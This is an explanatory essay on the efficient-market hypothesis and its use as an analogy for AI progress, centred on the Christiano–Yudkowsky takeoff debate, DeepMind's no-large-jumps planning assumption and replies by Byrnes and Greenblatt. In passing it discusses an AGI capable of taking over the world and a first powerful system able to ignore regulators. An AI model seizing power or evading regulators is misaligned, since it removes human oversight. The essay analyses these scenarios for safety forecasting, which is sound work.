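# The efficient-market hypothesis as an analogy for technological progress in AI

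## What does the efficient-market hypothesis say?

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim in financial economics that the price of a traded asset, such as a share in a company, already reflects the information available about it. If so, nobody can expect to use that information to beat the market, which means earning more than a diversified investment of similar risk would. Some writers on AI apply the same reasoning to research, and how well it applies there depends on exactly what the financial hypothesis claims.

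Many people first hear of the hypothesis through a joke. Two economists are walking down the street when one spots a $20 bill on the pavement. The other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. The etymologist Barry Popik, in *If it were a real $20 bill, someone would have picked it*, traces the joke in print to The Economist in 1984. In that version, a professor and a student are crossing a university quad and the money is a five-pound note. The $20 version had appeared by 1989.

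The joke makes the economist look silly because the bill is plainly there, but it leaves out how long the bill is likely to stay. The economist Burton Malkiel prefers a version, quoted in BusinessLive's *Hidden traps in investor thinking* (2021), in which any bills on the street "will not be there for long". People occasionally find money on the pavement, but money left there rarely lasts a week, because someone picks it up.

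### How a forecast ends up in the price

Suppose a share that pays no dividend trades at $100, and everyone learns, reliably, that it will be worth $110 next week. Buying at $100 would earn 10% in a week, so everyone with spare cash wants the share, but its owners have heard the same news and won't sell at that price. Somebody offers $104, which still leaves a profit of $6, so somebody else offers $107. The bidding stops at about $110, when there is no profit left worth bidding for. The rise that everyone expected next week has happened today, possibly with very few shares changing hands.

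The price stops slightly short of $110 because a buyer gives up a week's interest on the money. If safe savings pay 5% a year, a week's interest is about 0.1%, so the share settles near $109.89. *Understanding Asset Prices* (2013), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, gives the general rule that today's price should equal the expected value of tomorrow's over a very short period, when interest is close to zero and risk hardly matters. Over years, both interest and risk matter a lot.

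Prices also respond to uncertain news. If the news means a share has an even chance of being worth $120 or $100 next week, its expected value is $110, and the price goes to about that level, or slightly lower if investors want compensation for the risk. Next week the price rises or falls by roughly $10, and nobody could have predicted which.

Arbitrage is trading that profits from a mispricing and removes it in the process. In the strict sense, it carries no risk. In the Academy's example, two perfectly safe assets pay different rates of interest, say 5% and 3%. A trader sells the 3% asset short (borrows it and sells it), puts the proceeds into the 5% asset and keeps the difference. Since anyone could do this with any sum of money, the gap can't last. Buying the $100 share is arbitrage only in a looser sense, because in real life the news might turn out to be wrong.

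Nobody in these stories is trying to make prices accurate. Kellogg Insight's *The Groucho Marx Theory of Efficient Markets* (2019) stresses this point: investors look for cheap shares because they want money, and accurate prices are a by-product. (The title refers to a paradox, that markets stay efficient only while enough people doubt it and pay for research.)

Prices come to reflect known trading patterns, just as they reflect news. If shares reliably rose every Friday, traders would buy on Thursday and the rise would move to Thursday. Timmermann and Granger (2002), in *Efficient Market Hypothesis and Forecasting*, write that stable patterns "self-destruct" once a large number of investors discover them. Stocks once tended to do unusually well in early January, but Malkiel (2003), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis and Its Critics*, reports that traders now joke that this January effect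 is more likely to occur the previous Thanksgiving.

### The condition in symbols

The American economist Eugene Fama gave the hypothesis its standard wording: a market is efficient if prices always "fully reflect" available information. But Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, also conceded that this wording is too general to test. Economists get something testable by talking about returns instead. Franzoni (2026), in *The Efficient Market Hypothesis*, a set of lectures on asset pricing, writes the condition as

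E(ARₜ₊₁ | Iₜ) = 0, where ARₜ₊₁ = Rₜ₊₁ − Eᴹ(Rₜ₊₁).

t is today and t+1 is the end of the next period, which is a week away in the example. Rₜ₊₁ is the asset's return over that period, which is the change in price plus any dividend, as a fraction of the price paid. Eᴹ(Rₜ₊₁) is the normal return, meaning what an investor should expect for holding something that risky, according to a stated model of risk M. The abnormal return, ARₜ₊₁, is the actual return minus the normal return. Iₜ is the information available today, and E( · | Iₜ) is the average over everything that might happen, given that information. The whole line means that the abnormal return averages zero given today's information, though it can be far from zero in any particular week.

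At a price of $100, the share in the example has an expected return of 10%. The normal return is about 0.1%, so the expected abnormal return is 9.9% and the condition fails. At $109.89, the expected return is 0.1%, so the expected abnormal return is zero and the condition holds.

Checking whether abnormal returns average zero tests both market efficiency and the model of risk. If they don't average zero, the result doesn't show whether the market is inefficient or the model is wrong. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem.

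Fama also inferred from the hypothesis that no rule for picking, combining or timing purchases, however elaborate, has a positive expected abnormal gain if it uses only information that prices already reflect. Suppose a trader follows a rule that uses only the information in Iₜ to decide what amount αⱼ to put into each share j. The trader's expected abnormal gain is the sum of αⱼ × E(ARⱼ,ₜ₊₁ | Iₜ) over all the shares, and every term in that sum is zero.

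All of this leaves open what goes into Iₜ, and Fama sorted the possibilities into three forms, crediting the statistician Harry Roberts with the distinction between weak and strong:

- In the weak form, the information is the record of past prices. Studying charts earns nothing extra, and neither does a rule such as buying whenever the market rose yesterday.
- The semi-strong form adds everything else that is public, including earnings announcements, annual reports and stock splits.
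- The strong form adds private information. A director who knows about an unannounced merger couldn't profit from it, because the price would already reflect the merger.

Each form includes the one before it. Fama concluded in 1970 that there was no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form, though he called the full hypothesis "an extreme null hypothesis" and didn't expect it to be literally true. The strong form is the hardest to defend. The finance professor John Cochrane notes in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that share prices usually jump when inside information comes out. They wouldn't jump if they already reflected that information.

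### From Bachelier to Fama

The idea predates its name, going back to at least 1900, when the French mathematician Louis Bachelier studied prices on the Paris exchange. He started from the principle that a speculator's expected profit should be zero. Fama wrote that economists then ignored Bachelier for sixty years. Historians have since questioned that account, and Jovanovic (2012), in *Bachelier*, rejects the view that Bachelier was a forgotten forerunner.

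In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers kept finding that share prices behaved much like a random walk, a series in which each step is independent of the steps before it and the odds are the same every time. They had no rigorous explanation for this until 1965, when the American economist Paul Samuelson published *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly*. The paper derived a theorem that price changes in one period are uncorrelated with changes in the period before, with an expected gain of zero.

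A futures contract, which sets a price today for delivery later, illustrates the reasoning. Say traders expect wheat to fetch $6 a bushel at harvest if there is a drought and $4 if there isn't, and they think the two equally likely. The contract trades at $5. Tomorrow a weather forecast will move the chance of drought either up to 75%, which takes the contract to $5.50, or down to 25%, which takes it to $4.50. The two forecasts must be equally likely, since otherwise the chance of drought today wouldn't be 50%. The price is therefore certain to move tomorrow, but its expected change is zero.

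Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Being a martingale is a weaker requirement than being a random walk, because it restricts only the average change. The price can be efficient even if traders know that next week will be turbulent.

Fama and Samuelson each put forward a version of the hypothesis in the same year. According to the historian Thomas Delcey, Fama wanted to give investors practical advice, while Samuelson was interested in policy questions such as whether speculation benefits society. Fama's 1970 review brought the theory and the evidence together under one definition, and most later work starts from it.

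### What the hypothesis doesn't claim

Malkiel, who defends the hypothesis, calls a market efficient if investors can't earn above-average returns without taking above-average risks. Prices in such a market can still swing violently or look badly wrong in hindsight. Malkiel accepts that many investors are irrational, that investors made egregious mistakes during the internet bubble of 1999 and early 2000, and that share prices may move more than earnings and dividends can explain. Under this definition, a bubble refutes the hypothesis only if somebody could reliably have profited from it beforehand.

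Kellogg Insight defines the hypothesis more strictly, as the claim that price equals value, and by that definition the internet bubble is strong evidence against it. In a stock market, the claim that prices are right often goes together with the claim that nobody can beat them, which is why people shift from one to the other, but one can be true without the other. The second claim is the one that matters for the comparison with research.

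Crashes cause the same confusion. Cochrane points out that the hypothesis mainly predicts that price movements are unpredictable, so finance professors' failure to foresee a crash is consistent with it. Steady profits without risk would be much stronger evidence against it. Cochrane once told a reporter that markets were pretty efficient, and the reporter quoted him as saying that they were "self-regulating", which is a different claim. Efficiency also doesn't imply fairness. A market price is the point at which buyers and sellers balance, so an economist can call a wage efficient without calling it fair.

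### Efficient for whom?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, defined an efficient market as one whose average price movement *you* can't predict. Efficiency then depends on who is predicting, and Yudkowsky suggested that "relative efficiency" might be a better name. The stock market is efficient relative to an ordinary investor. It may not be efficient relative to the best hedge fund managers or a company's own executives, and no economist believes it is efficient relative to a superintelligence.

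Yudkowsky imagines asking such a superintelligence how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. Its answer won't be exactly right, but it would be odd to claim that the answer must be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, since the superintelligence will have taken that into account too. An ordinary investor is in much the same position with a share price. The price is probably wrong by some amount, but the investor can't tell whether it is too high or too low.

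Fama's review contains an early version of this idea. Fama argues that disagreement among investors doesn't make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently evaluate the available information better than prices reflect it. Suppose one analyst works out from a company's published accounts that its $100 share is worth $110, while everyone else reads the same accounts and arrives at $100. The market is efficient for everyone else, but the analyst can beat it, at least until the analyst's own buying pushes the price up.

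Yudkowsky uses "relative efficiency" to compare searchers within a single market, whereas Farmer and Lo, in *Frontiers of finance*, use it to compare one market with another, much as a shopper might compare refrigerators rated 40% and 35% efficient.

### What the mechanism needs

Cochrane says that efficiency follows from competition, relatively free entry and cheap information. Fama described an ideal market in which trading costs nothing, information is free and everyone agrees on what it implies. Those conditions would guarantee efficiency, but a market can come close without them. The story of the $100 share relies on more basic conditions, which are easy to overlook because stock exchanges mostly provide them.

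1. A visible price. Traders could see $100 on the screen and compare it with $110.
2. Free entry. Whoever noticed the gap could act on it, without needing anybody's permission or a job at a particular firm.
3. Capital. A person with $500 buys five shares and the price barely moves. Closing the gap takes people who can go on buying until it has gone.
4. The ability to buy and to sell short. Had the news been that the share would fall to $90, people who didn't own it would have had to borrow shares, sell them at $100 and buy them back at $90. This has often been harder than buying. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* describes New York Stock Exchange rules under which the lender of the shares kept the proceeds of the sale and paid no interest on them. A short seller could then profit only if the stock's total return was below zero. A share that was going to return 2% when it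 should have returned 8% was overpriced, and there was nothing in it for the short seller.
5. A quick payoff. A gain of 10% in a week attracts everyone. The same 10% spread over ten years is less than 1% a year, and a savings account may well do better.

If one of these is missing, a price can stay wrong even when people know it is wrong. Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable when nobody can profit from knowing that a price is wrong.

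Farmer and Lo applied the classical hypothesis to research and reached an absurd conclusion. If the market for biotechnology were efficient in that sense, nobody could develop a vaccine against AIDS, because someone would already have done it. They said the argument fails because it ignores how hard research is and how long it takes.

The comparison still appeals to people who think about AI because many well-funded laboratories are looking for the same improvements, and a cheap idea that made AI systems far more capable would be worth a fortune to whoever used it first. If such an idea were easy to find, the reasoning goes, somebody would have found it by now, so the remaining gains should be smaller and cost more to find.

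## How does the argument run from efficient markets to gradual AI progress?

The argument comes from a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff lasts days, people won't have much chance to notice a dangerous system and respond. If it lasts years, weaker systems will change the economy for some time before the dangerous ones arrive.

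The economist Robin Hanson took the gradual side in a debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the "gradualist torch" later passed to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano's case relies heavily on competition for profit, which makes it the closest to an efficient-market argument about AI.

### Christiano's argument

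Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. This applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. A slightly worse AGI would still transform the world. Christiano therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period (growth of about 19% a year) before it first doubled within a single year.

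The essay also makes an economic argument, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated at length. Suppose a project can raise $X to train an AGI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been profitable for someone to raise $X/2 and train one that merely transformed the world, because that project would have had six months of enormous profits to itself. If X is $10 billion, the earlier project costs $5 billion. By the same reasoning, someone should have preceded that project with a $2.5 billion one, and so on back to systems not much better than those already on sale. In a military version of the argument, a rival spends less money sooner to gain a smaller advantage, then uses it to take the bigger project's assets.

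In November 2021, in another conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano summarized the view in two rules of thumb. If a domain is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. If many people are working on something and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump would be surprising, and most of the progress won't come from jumps. Christiano presented these as descriptions of what typically happens, and guessed that AI will be typical.

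Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI that could do most human work would be worth an enormous amount of money.
2. When a domain is worth a lot of money, many people work on it.
3. Those people take the cheap gains first, so few cheap gains remain at the frontier (the best systems anyone has built).
4. Before anyone can build a given system, somebody can build a slightly worse one for less money, and the worse one is worth nearly as much.
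5. Somebody therefore builds the worse one first, having been preceded by somebody who built one that was worse still.

The conclusion is that frontier AI capability will usually rise in small steps, and that a discontinuity (a gain much larger than the earlier trend would predict) is unlikely.

The first three premises repeat the stock-market argument, with laboratories in place of traders. The fourth is an addition, and most of the dispute is about it. When everyone learned that the $100 share would be worth $110, traders could offer $104 or $107, because a price can take any value in between. An invention may not have a useful intermediate version. If a $5 billion system does nothing useful and a $10 billion system does everything, nobody can make money on the $5 billion system, so nobody builds it.

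### What corresponds to what?

Some of the financial terms carry over to research easily, and some don't carry over at all.

| In the stock market | Supposed counterpart in AI research | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | A laboratory, a researcher, or an investor who funds one | Good |
| Price | **No clear counterpart.** The nearest thing is the amount of money and talent already going into an idea | Nobody quotes a figure that others could call too low |
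| Information | Papers, code and test results, plus whatever each laboratory keeps to itself | Partial |
| Normal return | **No clear counterpart.** The nearest thing is what research spending usually yields | Nobody has a standard model of it |
| Arbitrage profit | The money or the lead that goes to whoever first uses a neglected idea | Partial: it depends on how much of the idea's value the discoverer can keep |
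| Correction | Rivals adopt the idea, and it stops being an advantage | Partial: the advantage goes, but no price moves to the right level |
| Short selling | **No clear counterpart** | A skeptic can refuse to fund an idea but can't sell it |

Christiano told Yudkowsky that it would be surprising if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X, but that a tenfold return wouldn't be surprising in a case picked out because it had worked. This exception is sensible, since failures lower the average return, but it makes the rule hard to test, because any spectacular success offered as a counterexample has also been picked out because it worked.

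The lack of short selling came up as a joke. Christiano said they didn't really buy the idea of a "weird powerful prototype" that goes from doing nothing to changing the world. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano seemed to be offering large quantities of it for short sale. In a real market Christiano could have done that, and everyone else could have seen from the price how many people agreed.

The row for correction leaves out a bigger difference. When traders correct a share price, the company itself doesn't change, but when a laboratory picks up a neglected idea, AI improves by a little or a lot, depending on the idea. Even if you know that somebody will pick up an idea quickly, you still don't know how much it will improve AI.

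### Three claims that people run together

"The AI research market is efficient" could mean at least three things:

- No cheap gains remain. Anything that would greatly improve AI for little money, someone has already done.
- Nobody can predict where the next gain will come from.
- Gains arrive in small steps.

A field can have no cheap gains left, unpredictable gains, or progress in small steps without having all three. If the only improvement left takes ten years and $10 billion to develop, and is no use until it's finished, the field has no cheap gains but will one day take a huge step. If a simple trick would double the performance of every AI system but nobody has thought of it, nobody can predict where that gain is, even though it is both cheap and large. Computer chips improved in small steps that were predictable. For decades, manufacturers roughly doubled the number of transistors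 on a chip every two years, and they planned their factories around it.

Christiano believes that gains arrive in small steps, partly because easy gains are scarce at the frontier. He expects AI performance to grow "relatively continuously and predictably", which is close to the opposite of how a market theorist views prices. In an efficient stock market, nobody can predict the part of a price change that goes beyond the normal return. An efficient-market argument for a smooth, predictable trend therefore needs an assumption beyond market efficiency.

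Yudkowsky rejects the view that AI progress comes in small steps, and he is fairly comfortable with unpredictability. When he and Christiano discussed Codex, an early AI coding assistant, Yudkowsky said he would have had no right to be surprised if the technology had stagnated for five years or advanced sharply in two. Christiano complained that somebody who predicts so little beforehand shouldn't take credit for being right afterwards.

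### Small changes in design, large changes in effect

Yudkowsky mainly objects to the premise that a slightly worse system is worth nearly as much. He estimates that chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world. Similarly, no company had 95% of Amazon's ideas and 10% of its value, and no cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

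A nuclear reactor shows how this can happen without any gap in the technology. Its behavior depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases, on average, by splitting atoms. Reactors with averages of 0.999 and 1.001 have almost the same design, but after 10,000 rounds the first has less than 0.01% of its original neutrons, while the second has about 22,000 times as many as it started with. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI could behave like this. Christiano expects a more gradual handover, in which AI first doubles the whole field's productivity, then doubles it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that.

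Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to do science or run a business, so there was no pressure for half-useful versions to appear first. Human engineers are trying to make AI useful, he argued, and if general intelligence is useful, they will accept a clumsy, expensive form of it early. Yudkowsky replied that what evolution selected for doesn't matter much. A small genetic change did open up a vast range of new abilities, so designs like that exist, and engineers might come across one.

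The chimpanzee case shows that such steep places exist, which the gradual view wouldn't lead you to expect. It is much weaker evidence about whether thousands of people looking for profit would reach one without noticing the slope beforehand, and it's only one case.

Yudkowsky also doubted the six months of enormous profits. He argued that regulation, not technology, sets most of the cost of aircraft, medicines and houses, so a system that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day might earn very little. If early systems can't earn money, nobody will race to build them, and the first one that matters could be one powerful enough to ignore regulators. Christiano thought this might be true of some countries but was unlikely to be true of the whole world, and he listed solar panels, robots, semiconductors and mining equipment among the things AI could still improve.

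They disagreed about past examples as well. Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo, the program from the laboratory DeepMind that beat the world's best Go players. Christiano replied that this is what happens when a field moves from single programmers to a large laboratory: there had been little money in computer Go, so there were easy gains left for DeepMind to take. AGI would have an industry behind it that had already spent trillions. (The two later argued over EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play.)

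Christiano argues that jumps are unlikely but still gives them substantial probability. In a comment on the November conversation, Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff, meaning that world output doubles within one year without first having doubled over four, and 10–20% on the wilder world that Yudkowsky imagines. Christiano had chosen that definition of a fast takeoff to describe growth faster than anything in history, but conceded that this was wrong after another commenter mentioned two possible precedents around the invention of agriculture.

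### How efficient is the research market?

One reader of that conversation summed up the disagreement as the question "how efficient and accurate is the AI research market?" On this reading, Christiano thinks the path to AGI will be obvious enough in advance that investors get an ordinary return on it, while Yudkowsky thinks AGI will come from some odd insight that nobody has priced in beforehand.

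Another commenter replied that the question has two parts, how hard a society tries to build AGI and how much its researchers' knowledge differs. A society could devote all its resources to AGI and still have researchers who know very different things, because the best way to search might be for many groups to try different approaches. One of those researchers might have good reasons for optimism, drawn from years of specialized work, that an investor couldn't learn quickly. In terms of relative efficiency, that researcher could beat the field even if almost no one else could.

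Readers raised two other objections, and both are stronger than they look. One concerns what counts as a field. The Wright brothers had few competitors if the field was heavier-than-air flight, but plenty if it was flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any surprise, a defender of the gradual view can say that the inventors were working in a subfield with few competitors. One reply was that progress should be jumpy in narrow fields and smooth in broad ones, because gains across subfields average out. That doesn't help if one subfield, such as nuclear weapons, matters far more than the others.

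The other objection is that smooth progress may attract crowds, rather than crowds making progress smooth. Perhaps people crowd into fields with many small, profitable improvements because those fields can employ them, while few enter a field whose next advance is one large and difficult idea. In that case, the size of today's AI industry is evidence about the kind of progress available today, but not much evidence about the next idea.

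Yudkowsky also objected to the comparison with markets. Financial markets had reacted late to the mortgage crisis and to Covid, even though traders can make money within days of being right. AI's effect on the economy isn't an asset market, so he asked why clever investors should make it arrive earlier and more smoothly than those reactions did.

Rob Bensinger, who took part in a further 2021 discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, questioned the appeal to how innovations usually go. Whether any algorithm exists that could reason about science as well as a person can, without needing much computing power, is a fact about the physical world, and Bensinger didn't see how the usual size of innovations could settle it. Past innovations can't settle it, but they do affect how likely it seems, because if such algorithms were common, people would presumably have come across more of them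 in other fields.

### Google DeepMind's version

Google DeepMind has since adopted the gradual view as a planning assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the company's safety strategy, assumes that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps. If that is right, researchers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the next few, without having to be ready for arbitrarily powerful AI immediately.

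The argument for gradual progress relies more on statistics than on profit. When thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into a problem, the work splits into many smaller problems. Some are complements, meaning progress needs all of them, as a car needs both an engine and brakes. A breakthrough on one makes little difference until the others catch up. Others are substitutes, meaning each adds to the total. If their contributions are partly independent, good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

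Good and bad luck can largely cancel out across many independent projects. Suppose a single project produces one unit of progress a year on average, give or take one unit, so it could easily produce nothing or twice the average. A hundred such projects produce 100 units a year on average. The variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of projects, so it is about 10 units, and a typical year lands within roughly 10% of the average. Luck cancels out much less if the projects tend to succeed or fail together, or if one project in a thousand contributes more than all the others combined.

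Shah and colleagues add that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so a single decisive insight becomes harder to find over time. This is the efficient-market part of their case, which they state in one sentence.

They then look at historical evidence from the researcher Katja Grace and her colleagues, who had searched for sudden leaps on measures that people were trying to improve and found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Given how wide the search was, Grace concluded that the chance of such a leap in AI was fairly low. But even a low chance isn't negligible when a single leap could matter so much.

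They also cite research on AI, including a study in which forecasters could predict a model's average score across many tests from models trained with a tenth of the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Errors that large allow for some surprise, but not for a leap from useless to superhuman.

Shah and colleagues state two limits to the assumption. First, it concerns progress relative to computing power, data and research effort, not progress per year. If AI systems take over AI research, effort and capability could multiply within months and the assumption would still hold, so "no large jumps" doesn't imply a calm decade. Second, the assumption may fail if researchers change to a radically different way of building AI, which would bring new subproblems and possibly a very different pace.

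### Wouldn't someone have found it already?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might be built along the lines of the human brain, worries about that possibility. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects that some other approach will, and that it will need very little computing power, perhaps no more than a single gaming graphics card.

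Byrnes anticipates the $20-bill reply, that someone would already have found an approach that good, and associates it with Christiano. Byrnes concedes that it's rare for a hugely profitable technology to appear suddenly when people could have invented it years before, but gives as examples wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (which puts more of the wood where batters tend to hit the ball) and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The first three came from fields with far smaller budgets than AI's, so they show that people overlook things, but not that thousands of well-paid people do.

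Mathematics was a better example. Solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would bring $1 million and lasting fame, but nobody had done it when Byrnes wrote. Byrnes argued that a problem can go unsolved for a long time and still have a short, elegant answer. Byrnes also mentions causal inference, the study of how to infer causes from data, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others developed a simple framework.

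Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People use the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to learn language, invent sciences and run companies, but nobody yet understands its algorithm despite decades and billions of dollars of research. Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. Several readers disagreed, arguing that LLMs may already work in much the same way or that the brain is much more complicated than Byrnes allows.

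The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought Byrnes had answered a weak form of the objection, and he offered a stronger one. It doesn't assume that someone would already have found the new approach. Greenblatt argues that whenever people find it, they'll find a poor version first. They might combine that version with LLMs, which would blend its gains into the existing trend. They would also run it on huge computer clusters before they learned to run it with less computing power. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a far larger machine to train a system that automates much of AI research, and to do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

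This argument drops the premise about easy gains and keeps the one about slightly worse versions. That makes it much better, because it works even if the field has overlooked something enormous. It does require the early versions to be good enough to notice.

Byrnes argues that a brain-like system does nothing that LLMs can't do until it is nearly finished, and that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of work. Another commenter objected that evolution built the brain through changes that were each useful at the time, so its parts should be useful separately. Somebody else replied that the modern steam engine also developed step by step, yet a person copying one piece by piece might have nothing useful until the last piece was in place.

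Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with modest computing power will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of better-funded groups. But Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one will come before extreme superintelligence. Greenblatt also counts the large investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, which predicted it, but thinks this evidence favors that view by only about two to one.

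In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Under this rule, a period that has already lasted *a* years has an *a*/(*a* + *t*) chance of lasting another *t* years. The transformer, the design behind LLMs, was nine years old, which gives an even chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, the broader method that LLMs use, the same calculation gives an even chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five.

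Alexander also says that the laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms, but don't pursue them because making LLMs bigger still produces gains and switching would be risky. He predicts that if LLMs stopped improving, the laboratories would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives, and then progress would continue from the same point at about the same rate.

Those proposals are like $20 bills that nobody picks up. A laboratory with limited staff and computers has a sound economic reason to leave them there, because it earns more by doing something else. But the proposals haven't been tested at full scale, so nobody knows what they are worth. Alexander notes that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, and that a new paradigm could use today's computers at once. That would shorten the wait, but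 it also weakens the case for gradual progress. Christiano expects a new technology to start out worse than the old one and attract investment as it improves, so that people see it coming. If a new paradigm got a frontier laboratory's entire computing power in its first year, people would have much less warning.

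## Does an efficient market rule out sudden jumps?

Christiano expects competition for profit to keep AI progress fairly smooth. Competition doesn't stop share prices from jumping, even in the most heavily traded markets. An efficient price can move by any amount in a day, as long as nobody can predict the average direction.

Suppose a drug company has a single product, and its shares trade at $50 the day before a trial result. If the drug works, each share will be worth $90. If it doesn't, each will be worth $10. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected value is $50 and the price is efficient (ignoring a day's interest and any compensation for risk). The shares will gain or lose 80% tomorrow. Everyone knows a large move is coming, but nobody can expect to profit by buying the shares or selling them short.

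A steady rise would give more reason than a jump to doubt that the market is efficient. If the share rose from $50 to $90 at a dollar a day, traders would notice after a week or two and bid it up at once, as they did with the $100 share, so the steady rise would become a jump.

The company could spread the movement out by releasing its news in pieces. Say it publishes an interim result that moves the chance of success to either 75% or 25%. The share goes to $70 or $30, and later to $90 or $10. To compare the two cases, square each price change and add up the squares. A single announcement gives 40² = 1,600. With an interim result, the first change gives 20² = 400, and the second gives 0.75 × 20² + 0.25 × 60² = 1,200 on average, which makes 1,600 again. The expected total is the same however the company releases the news, but the size of the steps depends on the release. (The interim result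 also makes a worse day possible, since a share at $70 can fall to $10.)

### Jumps in real markets

Whole markets jump too, even though an index averages over hundreds of companies. In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021) found 1,179 days from 1900 to 2023 on which the US market rose or fell by at least 2.5%. Those days make up 3.5% of trading days but half of the total squared movement, so the average jump day contributes about 28 times as much to that total as the average other day.

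The jumps also cluster. There were about three a year from 2012 to 2019, then 18 in 22 trading days in February and March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. Halfway through those 22 days, any trader could have guessed that more big moves were coming without knowing whether prices would rise or fall.

In the drug example, the price jumps because important news arrives all at once. Real jumps are often harder to explain. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) compared monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 1985 with news about seven economic series, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation. They forecast each series from past values and counted the forecast errors as news. That news explained about a fifth of the variance in returns, or roughly a third with a looser method.

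They then examined how the market reacted to 49 wars, elections and other major events from 1941 to 1987. Each event had led the front page of the New York Times and been reported in its business section as affecting investors, which should have favored large reactions. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on those days, against 0.56% on all days. It fell 4.37% on the Monday after Pearl Harbor and 6.62% after President Eisenhower's heart attack, but the squared movement on a typical event day was only about six times that of an ordinary day.

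Looking for news behind the 50 largest stock market moves since 1946 didn't explain much either. On September 3, 1946, the market fell 6.73%, and the Times reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". When the market fell by a fifth on October 19, 1987, the paper cited worries about the dollar and the trade deficit, neither of which was new that day. Cutler and colleagues doubted that public news about companies' underlying value could explain even half the variance in prices.

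Baker and colleagues ask an easier question and get a more reassuring answer. Their trained readers went through the next day's newspapers and recorded what reason, if any, journalists gave for each jump. Journalists gave no reason for 17% of the US jumps, and over the past 90 years that share has fallen from about 35% to 10%. They attributed over a third of the jumps to government policy. Some of these explanations must be storytelling. When the market rose 5% on December 26, 2018, the Wall Street Journal described investors as puzzled, the New York Times credited holiday shopping, and the Los Angeles Times gave three different explanations. But the explanations aren't arbitrary, because jumps that journalists attributed to monetary policy were much more common around the Federal Reserve's scheduled meetings. Baker and colleagues don't test whether the jumps were the right size for the news,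 which is closer to what Cutler and colleagues were asking.

Some information is never reported in the news and affects prices only because the people who have it trade on it. In *What moves stock prices?*, Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to separate the effects of this private information from those of public news and noise. They attribute 37% of the variance in returns to public news about individual companies, 24% to private information about them, 31% to noise and the remaining 8% or so to information about the market as a whole. These estimates depend on the model, but they attribute more of the movement in prices to information than the 1988 result did.

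Jumps without news are a problem for the claim that prices are right, but much less of a problem for the claim that nobody can beat the market. If the Times couldn't find a reason for the 1946 fall the day after it happened, it's hard to see how anyone could have predicted it.

Cutler and colleagues suggest that a small cause could produce a large jump because many investors treat the price itself as evidence of what a share is worth, so they don't step in when somebody else's trade moves it. During the 1987 crash, the owners of the vast majority of shares didn't trade at all.

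### Expected progress and actual progress

The same distinction came up in the discussion of Christiano's 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky. One commenter asked how the gradual view could explain startups that succeed where large companies fail. Another replied that you have to count the failed startups too, and that if startups as a group earn about 10%, that looks like an ordinary reward for risk. The first commenter didn't see what this had to do with smoothness, and wrote that a smooth curve of *expected* progress is very different from a smooth curve of actual progress.

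An efficient market can still produce enormous individual successes. If investors put $1 million into each of 100 startups, and 99 fail while one returns $110 million, they earn an unremarkable 10% overall, all of it from one company.

The same can happen to a whole field. Suppose AI systems score 100 on some test, and one missing idea would take them to 200. Everyone knows that somebody will find the idea within ten years, and that each year is equally likely. The expected score then rises in a straight line, from 100 now to 110 after one year and 200 after ten. The actual score stays at 100, possibly for years, and then doubles. A forecaster who drew the straight line would have made no mistake, even though the line matches none of the ten possible histories.

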